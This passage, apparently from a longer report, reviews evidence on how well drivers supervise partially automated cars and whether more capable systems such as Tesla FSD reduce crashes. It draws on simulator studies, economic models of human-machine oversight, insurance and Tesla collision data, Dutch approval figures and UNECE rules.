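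Two further studies partly answer that doubt. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) looks at how 54 of the participants behaved before the object appeared. Three behaviours were associated with a later crash: looking at the road ahead too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common, seen in 70% of those who crashed. So many of them had been supervising poorly for some time, even though they were looking at the object at the end.

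In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019) measured drivers' trust in adaptive cruise control during simulator drives. Drivers pressed or released paddles on the steering wheel to show how far they trusted the system. It handled everything for two 20-minute drives and most of a third. Then a trailer ahead swerved round a stopped vehicle, and five of the ten drivers with usable data hit that vehicle. Drivers who trusted the system more during the event braked later, with a correlation of 0.75, but this is based on nine people. The correlation is also partly circular, because a driver who has spotted the danger will both stop trusting the system and brake.

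Some drivers on ordinary roads also expect partial automation to do more than its makers intended. Kim and colleagues (2022) followed 50 drivers of partially automated cars. Some complained that the car had performed badly when another vehicle cut in or the lane markings were blurred, although the system had been working as designed.

Victor and colleagues found that people can fail to act after reliable automation, as Bainbridge predicted. But all 76 drivers in Gothenburg had the same half hour of smooth driving, so the study does not show whether fewer would have crashed if the car had made a few mistakes in that time.

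### The Tesla drivers who took over in time

The strongest opposing evidence comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Lex Fridman and colleagues recorded Tesla owners driving their own cars. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* reports that these drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles and maintained "functional vigilance", which means that a driver may look away as long as she looks back in time to deal with trouble.

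The team examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, picked out those that involved a challenging situation, and judged whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary for readers of the technology site Slashdot, gives the results for 8,682 such situations. Drivers anticipated 90.6% of them and responded promptly to another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and no driver responded slowly or missed the problem in any of the situations.

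Autonocast's podcast episode *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study* noted that the MIT paper contradicted existing research on how people deal with automation. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* accused the researchers of relying too much on machine learning and avoiding the difficult questions of human behaviour.

A more specific objection is that the team's method will find few cases in which a driver should have taken over but didn't. The team examined moments when Autopilot disengaged, and Autopilot usually stays on if the driver fails to take over and nothing comes of it.

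Even if the count of zero missed responses is accurate, it doesn't rule out a meaningful risk. The recordings cover 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot, with a challenging situation roughly every 13 Autopilot miles. Finding no misses in 8,682 situations is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,900. At that rate, there would be a missed response about every 38,000 miles. One person would take a few years to drive that far, but a large fleet would have a missed response every day.

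By contrast, Electrek reported that a later analysis of the same driving data, which examined where drivers look, found a noticeable decrease in attention with Autopilot on. CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) objected to headlines that turned this into a claim that every Autopilot user becomes inattentive. The analysis covered 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on a highway, and a glance away from the road does not prove distraction.

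The two MIT results can both be true. A driver may look away more often and still catch nearly everything, because she looks back when traffic thickens or she nears a junction, and most challenging situations come with warnings like these. The rubbish bag in Gothenburg came with barely any warning. The situations the Tesla owners handled well were mostly ones they could anticipate, so their record is little evidence of how drivers handle sudden ones.

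The Tesla owners' vigilance may be consistent with Bainbridge's argument. Someone who has to deal with a challenging situation every 13 miles gets constant practice and reminders that the system has limits. Autopilot's imperfections may therefore have kept its users alert, in which case their vigilance would be a poor guide to how closely they would supervise a better version. This explanation fits the data, but the MIT team observed only one product and could not compare it with one that needed help less often.

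### Which studies varied reliability?

| Study | What the researchers compared | Reliability of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Greenlee and colleagues | Assistance on and manual driving | Not varied |
| *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* | Assistance on and manual driving | Not varied |
| Dunn and colleagues | Assistance on and manual driving, by experience | Whatever drivers met in everyday use |
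| Reagan and colleagues | Manual driving, cruise control alone, and cruise control with steering | Not varied; the amount of automation was |
| IIHS survey | Users of three products | Differed along with everything else about the products |
| Victor and colleagues | Two kinds of obstacle, with and without a hands-on rule | High for everyone |
| *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* | No comparison group | One product in everyday use |

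Lee and colleagues (2020, 2021) came closer to answering this question with simulator experiments in Japan. Some drivers experienced a failure because the system met conditions it wasn't designed for, and others because it malfunctioned. Trust fell after both kinds of failure, and fell further after a malfunction, but it recovered once the system had run for a while without error. This supports the idea that failures keep drivers wary, and suggests that the wariness fades. However, the finding is about how much drivers said they trusted the system, not how well they watched the road.

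Comparing roads is a rough substitute for varying the system, because the same car performs better on some roads than on others. In Germany, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that trust in partial automation rose during drives on rural roads and fell during drives in the city. Drivers seem to adjust to how well the car is performing. But city traffic also demands more attention however well the system performs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reliability.

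Drivers may also use a less capable system less. Neuhuber and colleagues (2022) found that sceptical drivers used the assistance less, and that drivers with more trust in it monitored it less. Some of the people whom a poor system would keep alert will instead switch it off and lose whatever protection it offers.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested the extreme case of a system that fails on every trip. They put 24 people in a simulator on a country road with slow traffic to overtake. On each 1.4 km automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning unless the driver intervened. Participants knew that the system might cause collisions, so they had little chance to become over-reliant on it.

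George and colleagues studied meaningful human control by testing whether drivers still felt in control and responsible. Meaningful human control requires that an automated system respond to the reasons of the people concerned and that responsibility for what it does can be traced to at least one person. The experiment compared a mode in which driver and system steer at the same time with one in which the system stops steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel. The more the driver and the system pulled against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them, and participants complained when the wheel resisted their corrections. The researchers call these results preliminary, since all the participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university. Still, the experiment shows that good supervision depends on whether drivers can control the car as well as on whether they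 pay attention.

The Department for Transport warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on Level 2 research for newer systems, particularly those that start manoeuvres themselves. Most of the cars in its 59 studies kept their lane and their distance, and some changed lane when the driver told them to. When a car changes lane on its own, the driver has to work out what it is about to do and whether to stop it, which is a different task from noticing that it has drifted. A better system may also give her less practice. At the rate the MIT team recorded, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with assistance would face about 770 challenging situations. If a better system cut that a hundredfold, she would face about eight a year, nearly seven weeks apart on average. She would be safer only if her supervision declined by less than the number of situations that need it.

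## Can improving the system make driving less safe?

When a system improves it makes fewer errors, but the driver may catch a smaller share of those that remain. What matters for safety is how many errors get past both of them:

uncaught errors per kilometre = errors per kilometre × share of errors the driver misses

An error here is anything the car does, or fails to do, that will cause a crash unless the driver steps in, such as driving on towards a fallen ladder. An improvement makes driving less safe when the share of errors the driver misses rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. For example, if errors become ten times rarer but the driver misses five times the share she missed before, half as many errors go uncaught. If she misses twenty times the share, twice as many go uncaught.

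The figures in this table are invented, to show how the sum can come out.

| System | One error every | Driver misses | One uncaught error every |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 km | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 km |
| B | 10,000 km | 1 in 5 | 50,000 km |
| C | 1,000,000 km | 9 in 10 | 1.1 million km |

System B is the worst of the three because it leaves the most errors uncaught, even though it makes errors 100 times less often than A. B's driver misses a share of errors 200 times larger than A's driver does, so uncaught errors double. System C makes errors 100 times less often than B, while the share its driver misses is only 4.5 times larger, so uncaught errors fall to about 1/22 of B's level.

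The argument has a limit because a driver cannot miss more than 100% of errors. A system that errs less than once in 100,000 km is safer than A even if its driver misses every error, so an improvement on A can make driving less safe only if the new system errs more often than that. Even then, the new system can be safer than A if its driver misses few enough errors. With an error every 1,000 km, she can miss up to 1% before the car is less safe than A, and with one every 10,000 km, up to 10%. If B's driver missed 1 in 20 errors instead of 1 in 5, B would be twice as safe as A.

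### Supervising test drivers

Bainbridge explained why people supervise reliable machines badly, but she did not weigh the worse supervision against the gain in reliability. Koopman and Osyk (2019) did so in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, for prototype driverless cars supervised by an employee. They multiplied the software's failure rate by the share of failures that the supervisor doesn't deal with. They pointed out that this share depends nonlinearly on the failure rate, so a prototype becomes harder to supervise as it matures.

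A prototype that needs correcting every few minutes keeps its supervisor alert, and the main dangers are that she responds wrongly or gets tired. Once it needs correcting only every few days, she has little reason to expect trouble in the next minute, yet failures are still common enough for her lapses to matter. Later, failures are so rare that even a poor supervisor is adequate, especially if the software detects most of them and warns her. A developer who relaxes supervision as the software improves may therefore relax it at the worst time. This argument rests on reasoning and hypothetical curves, and nobody has plotted such a curve from measurements.

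Koopman and Osyk suggest a similar analysis for highly capable production cars. The problem may be worse in these cars, because a developer can train test supervisors, limit their shifts and replace those who do badly, but a carmaker cannot do this with its customers. A customer's car may also stay at the less safe stage of development for years, while a test programme passes through it on the way to a finished product.

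Some companies would rather develop full autonomy than a partly automated car that relies on its driver. Hawkins, at the University of York, cites the driverless-taxi company Waymo as holding that this is safer. He finds the choice difficult because assistance that works correctly can make cars safer in the meantime.

### Why people may work harder with a weaker machine

The economists Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model the same problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where an organisation pairs a worker with a machine. The machine finds the best option with probability *E*, and the worker finds it with probability *e*, which depends on how hard she tries. If the worker and the organisation want the same thing, the pair fails only when neither finds the best option, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*). This is the driving formula,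 with 1 − *E* as the machine's error rate and 1 − *e* as the share of those errors the human misses.

The worker's effort matters only when the machine fails, so she tries less as the machine improves. In Athey and colleagues' simplest case, her chance of covering a machine failure (*e*) equals the machine's failure rate (1 − *E*). The pair then fails 16% of the time with a machine that succeeds 20% of the time, 25% with one that succeeds 50% of the time, 16% at 80%, and about 1% at 99%. An organisation whose machine succeeds less than half the time would therefore prefer a worse one. But the model also gives conditions under which a better machine is always preferable, such as when human effort responds only weakly to the machine's quality. A better machine can therefore make the pair fail more often in theory, but the model doesn't establish whether this happens in cars.

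In the simple case, a worker with no machine tries as hard as possible and never fails, so no imperfect machine can improve on leaving her alone. This does not carry over to driving, because unassisted drivers do crash. In the model, people also try harder when they hold the final decision, but only because they and the organisation want different things. A driver and her car's maker both want a lane change to be safe, so this part of the theory gives little reason to make her confirm it.

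In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a similar model and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. He hired each of them to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their applications, and he could check these judgments against the applicants' test scores. Some recruiters worked without help. Others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and he told them how accurate theirs were. The recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy, and the first 12 applications were practice.

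Recruiters with the 75% tool spent more time on each application than those with the 85% tool, followed its advice less often and judged more accurately. The advantage was statistically significant on only one of two measures, the one that also counted how confident they were. As in the invented table, performance dipped partway as the tool improved, but it was best with the perfect tool and worst with no tool. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker tool's advantage. With the perfect tool, they did worse than novices because they overruled it more. The driving formula leaves out this kind of mistake, in which a driver can cause a crash by overriding a correct action.

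Dell'Acqua's experiment is careful, and it is the best direct evidence that a less reliable machine can produce a better joint result. But its conditions were very different from driving. The two imperfect tools were wrong about once in every four to seven applications, whereas a driver may go weeks without meeting a serious error. The recruiters knew how good their tool was, which drivers rarely do, and they never had to respond within two seconds. Rarer errors would probably make people even less vigilant, but Dell'Acqua did not test that.

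Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a related analysis by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who teach at Wharton, in which the pay needed to keep a reviewer vigilant rises sharply as the machine's errors become rarer. Nobody pays a driver to watch the road, so her reward is the crashes she avoids. If errors become a hundred times rarer, an hour of watching prevents a hundredth as many crashes but is just as tedious. Her incentive is weaker still because some of the harm from a crash falls on whoever she hits.

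The missed share can also rise for reasons other than falling effort. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that more assistance can lower results in a model where people's skills depend on how they work. A driver who rarely brakes hard herself may see the error in time and still respond badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which a weak machine can worsen a person's decisions even without laziness or loss of skill, because the two rely partly on the same information and the person counts it twice. On a road with low sun, the driver sees nothing ahead and is reassured that the car isn't slowing, although the same glare has blinded its camera. In this model, withholding the machine is best until it becomes good enough.

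### What the calculation leaves out

We need the missed share to place a real car in the table, but hardly anyone has measured it. The two closest figures are 28% on the Gothenburg test track and at most about 1 in 2,900 among the Tesla owners MIT studied. These differ several hundredfold, and neither study can show how fast the share rises as a system improves.

Most researchers measure attention instead. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) had seven people supervise a car in Sydney over 25 laps, and used a camera to compare the direction of their heads with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. They found that attention declined as people got used to the car, and classed it as low in ten laps. But their software sorted the laps into two groups by similarity, so "low" only means low compared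 with the other laps. The study also didn't measure whether drivers caught the car's errors, so they may have caught every error even in the "low" laps.

Errors also differ in severity, which can reverse the result. Another invented system drifts in a bend every 100 km and fails to brake for a stopped vehicle every 50,000 km. Its driver misses 1 in 1,000 drifts and, because the drifts keep her alert, only 1 in 50 braking failures. The maker then fixes the drifting. With nothing to correct from day to day, the driver misses 1 in 5 braking failures.

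| | Uncaught drifts | Uncaught braking failures | Uncaught errors of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | One per 100,000 km | One per 2.5 million km | One per 96,000 km |
| After | None | One per 250,000 km | One per 250,000 km |

By a simple count of crashes, the car is more than twice as safe. But drivers now run into stopped vehicles ten times as often, and if those crashes are much worse than the ones that drifting caused, the improvement has increased the total harm. A proper calculation would take each kind of error, multiply its rate by the share that drivers miss and the average harm, then add up the results.

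The example assumes that having to correct the car's drifting keeps a driver alert to everything else. Koopman instead describes drivers learning which functions to trust one at a time. If the car handles traffic lights well but struggles where an exit ramp splits off, they will relax at the lights and stay ready at the ramps. On that view, fixing the drifting wouldn't make drivers less alert to stopped vehicles, because they had already stopped worrying about them. Small flaws have a protective side effect only if alertness carries over from one function to another, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it does.

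Comparing A, B and C also leaves out driving without assistance. RAND, a US research organisation, puts the 2013 rates on American roads at 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one injury per 2.1 million km and one death per 148 million km. System B has about 42 uncaught errors in 2.1 million km. If more than one in 42 of them injures somebody, B's errors alone cause more injuries than human driving does. For C, the threshold is about one in two. The comparison is rough because the American figures include city streets, which partial automation often avoids, and leave out unreported injuries.

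Assistance also prevents some crashes that people would cause, for example by holding the lane while a driver is drowsy. It makes driving safer overall if it prevents more harm than its uncaught errors cause. So B could be worse than A and still better than no assistance, as the 85% tool was for the recruiters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of many experiments, offers weak evidence for optimism. On average, people working with a machine did worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than either alone where the person was better than the machine. For now, the person is better in most Level 2 cars, which could not safely drive without anyone watching. The evidence is weak because judging a problem with a machine's prediction beside it is unlike waiting for a rare failure.

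### Failing on purpose, or doing less

If drivers supervise an imperfect system better, a regulator could in theory require systems to be imperfect. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, a briefing for the road-safety group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), Mütze (2024) considers the MIT team's hypothesis that Autopilot's frequent shortcomings kept its users attentive. He points out that safe use would then require a system that regularly fails, and that a rule requiring this would regularly endanger the car's occupants and everyone around them, which he calls "utterly unacceptable".

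The formula does not account for this objection. In the invented table, a maker that degraded B until it performed like A would halve the number of uncaught errors. But the maker would certainly cause errors, while nobody has measured the gain in attention, and some of the people hurt would be pedestrians who never chose the system. Bainbridge also points out that people stop trusting a machine deliberately made to fail. Mütze is right to reject such a rule.

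Koopman's objection does not apply to a system that does less but does it reliably. He distinguishes limitations, which are predictable boundaries that a driver understands and can comfortably handle, from misbehaviours, which surprise her. In his example, the driver of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at every one. If the car has stopped at 999 in a row, she will not be ready when it fails to stop at the thousandth. It may be safer to leave every stop sign to the driver, as with traffic lights.

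Another hypothetical example shows when such a function is worth adding. Suppose an unassisted driver runs one stop sign in 10,000. If the car fails at one sign in 1,000 and the driver misses nine in ten of those failures, the car runs about one sign in 1,100, so it would be safer to leave the signs to the driver. With the same driver, the function helps only once the car fails at fewer than one sign in 9,000. A maker could therefore withhold the function until then, without selling a car that is unreliable by design.

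Knowledge at Wharton similarly concludes that organisations do better with a machine that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than with one that is uniformly reliable, because people can focus their checks on the weak tasks. In a car, the division between what the system handles well and what it handles badly has to be simple enough for an ordinary driver to remember. "All stop signs" is easier to remember than "stop signs partly hidden by trees".

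Limiting a system to fewer functions helps less with the functions it keeps. A car that only keeps its lane and its distance may still go 10,000 km between serious errors, and a driver who has to stop at signs herself will not necessarily notice any sooner that the car has started to steer towards a barrier.

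## Do crash records show that more capable systems are safer?

Crash records are useful even without a figure for how many errors drivers fail to catch. They count the errors that neither the driver nor the system caught, and a fair comparison also accounts for the crashes the system prevented. If capable assistance makes driving safer overall, cars that have it should crash less than similar cars without it, with similar drivers on similar roads. Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone has found cars that match closely enough to compare.

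### Insurance claims and police records

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of the IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. IIHS (2024) summarises its comparisons of cars of the same make with different equipment. Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles if they had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPilot Assist, which adds lane centring, reduced claims further. BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 had 13% fewer such claims if they had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and 25% fewer with adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation, Driving Assistant Plus, made no statistically significant difference beyond that.

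These claims don't show whether the assistance was on or what kind of road the car was on, so a real benefit could be hard to detect. Suppose a tenth of all claims would come from driving where the assistance is used if it were switched off. If the assistance prevented 30% of those crashes, total claims would be only about 3% lower.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) looked for such a hidden benefit. She took police-reported crashes of the same Nissan and BMW models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, kept only the types that partial automation might prevent, and separated motorways from other roads. The Nissan results initially appeared to show a benefit. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, rear-end crash rates were 49% lower with warning and emergency braking, 54% lower with adaptive cruise control added, and 62% lower with ProPilot Assist added as well.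 Taken at face value, these figures mean that adding ProPilot Assist removed about 17% of the remaining rear-end crashes. Crashes in which the car left its lane were 44% less frequent with ProPilot Assist and lane-departure prevention together, although lane-departure prevention alone had no significant effect.

But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must have been responsible, and Cicchino suspected the headlights. Rogues had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPilot Assist were more likely to have better ones. The differences in crash rates were also greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes, the only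 type she could study because the cars with partial automation also had a more advanced system for preventing frontal crashes.

In an earlier bulletin, HLDI reported early evidence that ProPilot Assist was preventing crashes. The later results show that a comparison can easily mislead, even between cars of the same model.

David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature like power windows. The data support that for the systems studied, in that any safety benefit was too small to detect. They don't show harm either, since the cars with partial automation did not crash more often. They suggest that most of the measurable benefit comes from emergency features, so limiting continuous assistance of this older kind would reduce safety only slightly if emergency braking were left alone. However, the BMW and Nissan systems only kept their lane and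 their distance, and a much more capable system might prevent crashes that they couldn't.

### Tesla's collision figures

Most of the evidence that more capable systems are safer comes from Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system (FSD) turns at junctions, handles roundabouts and changes lanes unprompted, but it is still Level 2. According to Teslarati (2026), Tesla reported one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD on over twelve months in North America, and one every 2.2 million miles in Teslas driven manually with safety features such as emergency braking. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's estimate for the average American driver as one every 660,000 miles. By these figures, FSD looks eight times as safe as the average driver, but only 2.4 times as safe as a person driving a Tesla manually.

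The eightfold figure compares different kinds of crash. Tesla counts a collision in its own cars as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. For the national average, it counts every vehicle in a crash after which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed, and many of those vehicles will not have deployed an airbag. In a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that federal data include a separate airbag category that would have matched better. They also object to comparing fairly new Teslas with a much older national fleet. Koopman dismissed the November 2025 edition of Tesla's report as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

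Tesla calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the more valid one. *Article 39*, a dataset Tesla compiled to support its application for European approval, breaks this comparison down by road type. The figures cover North America from January to October 2025.

| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Same, manual with safety features | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
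|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63% | 46% |
| Main road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 11% | 10% |
| Busier urban street | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22% | 33% |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4% | 11% |

FSD has the lower collision rate on every type of road. But a larger share of its miles are on motorways, where everyone crashes less, and that inflates the overall ratio. With all roads pooled, manual driving has 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile in these figures. Manual drivers on FSD's mix of roads would have had about 750 major collisions in the 1.9 billion miles that FSD covered. FSD had 382, so the ratio falls to about 2.0.

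Half as many major collisions would still be a large benefit if FSD were the cause. Tesla concedes that it can't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and if they switch it off in heavy snow or before a junction they don't trust it with, their hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla also limits the FSD figures to cars with its newest computer and cameras, but doesn't limit the manual driving figures in the same way. People who pay for FSD may drive differently from other owners. These differences could easily account for part of the gap, though nothing published shows how much.

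The results also depend on how crashes are attributed. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a car that has put itself in a bad position and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts that as manual driving. A 30-second window would include such crashes, but also some that had nothing to do with the system. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing both counts. The senators add that a severe crash may destroy the equipment that reports it. That could make Teslas look safer relative to the national average, but it affects manually driven Teslas too, so it should distort the comparison between FSD and manual driving in Teslas less.

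The collision rate with FSD on depends partly on the person supervising it. The rate is suitable for comparing a driver using FSD with a driver alone, but it is weak evidence of how well the system itself drives. Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates.

Tesla reports 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes with FSD than in manual driving, but only 45% fewer major collisions on motorways overall. The 99% figure is hard to believe as it stands. The two groups of lane changes probably differ in kind. For example, if swerving out of a lane to avoid a crash counts as a lane change, the manual group will include many that were already emergencies.

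### Older and newer versions of the same system

Tesla's data also allow a rough comparison between two versions of the same system, which most studies of drivers lack. At the end of 2024, Tesla released version 13 of FSD, a major update, and it says drivers have disengaged the system less often since then. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of major collisions in Teslas using FSD on roads other than motorways fell 41%, from 0.58 to 0.34 per million miles. The rate in manually driven Teslas on such roads fell about 3%, so safer traffic in general can't explain the difference.

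On motorways, however, the collision rate with FSD rose from 0.101 to 0.118. The 2024 figure is based on only 29 collisions, so the true change could be anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise.

The result off motorways is the best evidence so far that a better system can reduce crashes even though people supervise it less. The system's error rate seems to have fallen faster than drivers' ability to catch errors. However, total FSD mileage grew about four and a half times in the same period, so many of the 2025 drivers were probably new to the system, and new users tend to watch more carefully. There is also too little motorway data to rule out a drop in safety on motorways, where the system may already have been most reliable.

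### Twenty-four million kilometres in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. In June it announced that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with it "without any relevant incidents", in TechCentral.ie's English wording. This can't mean that there were no collisions, because Tesla's own Dutch count, which covers almost the same distance, includes three. AutoWeek's *Zelfrijdende Tesla's in Nederland 3,5 keer minder vaak* reports that Tesla counted none in 16.6 million km on motorways and all three in 7 million km elsewhere.

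The distance also provides little evidence about severe crashes, which are rare however people drive. A round figure for Dutch roads is one death per 200 million km, with an assumed ten serious injuries for every death.

| Outcome | Assumed ordinary rate | Expected in 24 million km | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | One per 200 million km | 0.12 | 89% |
| Serious injury | One per 20 million km | 1.2 | 30% |

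An ordinary fleet with no special technology would therefore most likely have gone without a death, and could quite easily have gone without a serious injury. At the American death rate that RAND gives, the chance of seeing no death would still be 85%. Driving 24 million km without a death is also statistically compatible with a death rate as high as one per 8 million km, 25 times the assumed ordinary rate. Ruling out a rate above the ordinary one would take about 600 million km without a death. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that European users were driving about 1 million km a day with FSD by September 2026. At that pace, covering 600 million km would take about 20 months.

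Minor crashes are more informative because there are more of them. At the rate for manually driven Teslas in the same Dutch data, FSD would have had about eight collisions over its distance and mix of roads, but Tesla counted three. If FSD's true rate were the same as the manual rate, there would be about a 3% chance of three or fewer collisions. By 24 August, Tesla had recorded 12 collisions in 102.1 million km with FSD across five European countries, compared with 627 in 1,295.7 million km of manual driving. Tesla presents this as 4.1 times fewer crashes. Adjusting for FSD's larger share of motorway driving lowers the ratio to about 3.4, and with only 12 collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5. EVwire reported that FSD had no motorway collisions in Europe a month earlier, but by late August it had three.

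These figures favour FSD, but they have the same weaknesses as the American ones, and they come from drivers who were new to the system. By mid-June the average Dutch car had driven only 600 km with it.

Autoblog.nl's *RDW fileert kritiek op Tesla FSD* quotes RDW as saying that it verified how Tesla collected its data, had its own experts review the analysis, and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that it used data from Tesla's most recent models without FSD for comparison. This should reduce the problem of vehicle age. Independent researchers nevertheless called the figures Tesla supplied misleading marketing, according to a Reuters investigation cited in NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right,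 because RDW has kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request.

The authority's own conclusions are also narrower than they may sound. CNA's *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* quotes it as saying that FSD is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". If those other systems prevent as few crashes as the BMW and Nissan ones, that is a low standard. When RDW approved FSD, it went further and said that using the system correctly contributes positively to road safety. That claim covers only correct use, and the main worry about such systems is that people will stop supervising them correctly. The European Transport Safety Council challenged the claim within a week in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

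In its latest update, at the end of November, RDW said that no relevant incident had required it to intervene since April. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) notes that the system may still have made mistakes and drivers may still have had to take over. The update gave no new figure for distance driven and none for how often drivers took over. San Vicente (2026), in *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »*, repeats the 24 million km, but that total dates from June.

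### What American crash reports contain

Since manufacturers choose which statistics to publish, compulsory reports should be a better source. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report crashes in which an automated system of Level 2 or higher was on at the time of the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The reports can include the time and place, the car's speed, the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and a description of what happened.

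Crash reports can't provide a crash rate, because makers don't have to disclose how many cars have the system or how far people drive with it. A maker with a hundred reports may have a dangerous system or just a popular one. Makers whose cars transmit crash data will also learn of more crashes than makers that rely on customers to call. NHTSA treats the reports as an early warning of possible defects, which is reasonable because a strange crash can justify an investigation even if nobody knows how common such crashes are.

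That use depends on the details, which Tesla routinely withholds as confidential business information. In their letter, the senators call it the only company that regularly does this. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases that Electrek had matched to Tesla's reports. On the evening of 6 October 2025, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway when a lorry struck it and pushed it into another, killing the driver. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup truck hit the back of another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on an Arizona motorway, and that driver died too. In both reports, Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged and gave the car's speed as 0 mph, but redacted the narrative, the software version and the field on the system's operating area.

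Without those details, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a reason to improve the car's perception. Or the driver may have fallen asleep or become ill. FSD is designed to slow to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings for long enough, so in that case the system worked as intended. The fault would then lie in a design that stops the car in a live lane, which would be a reason to make the car able to reach the hard shoulder. The redactions also hide whether each car was running FSD or the simpler Autopilot. Tesla's data for European regulators don't help, because cars built in 2020 lack the newest hardware and so fall outside the FSD figures.

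### A comparison that would answer the question

The senators want NHTSA to collect data on mileage, fleet size, crash severity, road type and operating conditions. Anyone could then calculate crash rates, but drivers would still choose when to use the system, so the difficult miles would still count as manual driving.

A maker could avoid this by releasing a new version to randomly chosen owners at least a year before giving it to other owners of the same model. Researchers would then use police and insurance records to compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the assistance was on. The five-second rule would no longer matter, and a crash would count even if it destroyed the car's transmitter. The two groups would have similar drivers, headlights and roads, and a year would give people time to get used to the system. A third group, with emergency braking but no continuous assistance,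 would show whether either version is better than none.

Such a trial would need many cars, but it is feasible. If major collisions happen about as often as they do in manually driven Teslas, a trial with about 140,000 cars split between two groups, each car driven 10,000 miles, would have a good chance of detecting a 20% difference in collision rates. Detecting a 10% difference would take nearly 600,000 cars. Deaths are too rare to compare in a trial of this size, so researchers would have to use injuries and airbag deployments, and count harm to pedestrians and cyclists as well as to people in the cars. The same method could test a single limit by letting half the cars change lanes unprompted while the other half, with otherwise identical software, wait for the driver to confirm.

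## Does a supervising driver justify accepting gaps in the system?

Regulators have no trial of this kind to consult when they decide whether a system may go on sale. They rely instead on the argument that a supervising driver makes up for the system's gaps.

UNECE builds this argument into the wording of Regulation 171. "The system shall" means that the system must always meet the requirement, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" means that the system should generally meet it, although circumstances may make that impossible or inappropriate. For example, the system need only aim to detect its own boundaries, because nobody expects it to recognise every one. "Shall be designed to" is used for requirements that are hard to verify from the car's behaviour, so the approval authority examines the design instead.

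UNECE treats traffic law similarly. If the car starts a manoeuvre itself, its maker must have designed it to follow national traffic rules. If the driver starts it, the system only assists and need not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. In that case, UNECE deems the driver's involvement to compensate for incomplete compliance. A Level 3 system gets no such allowance and must manage every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain.

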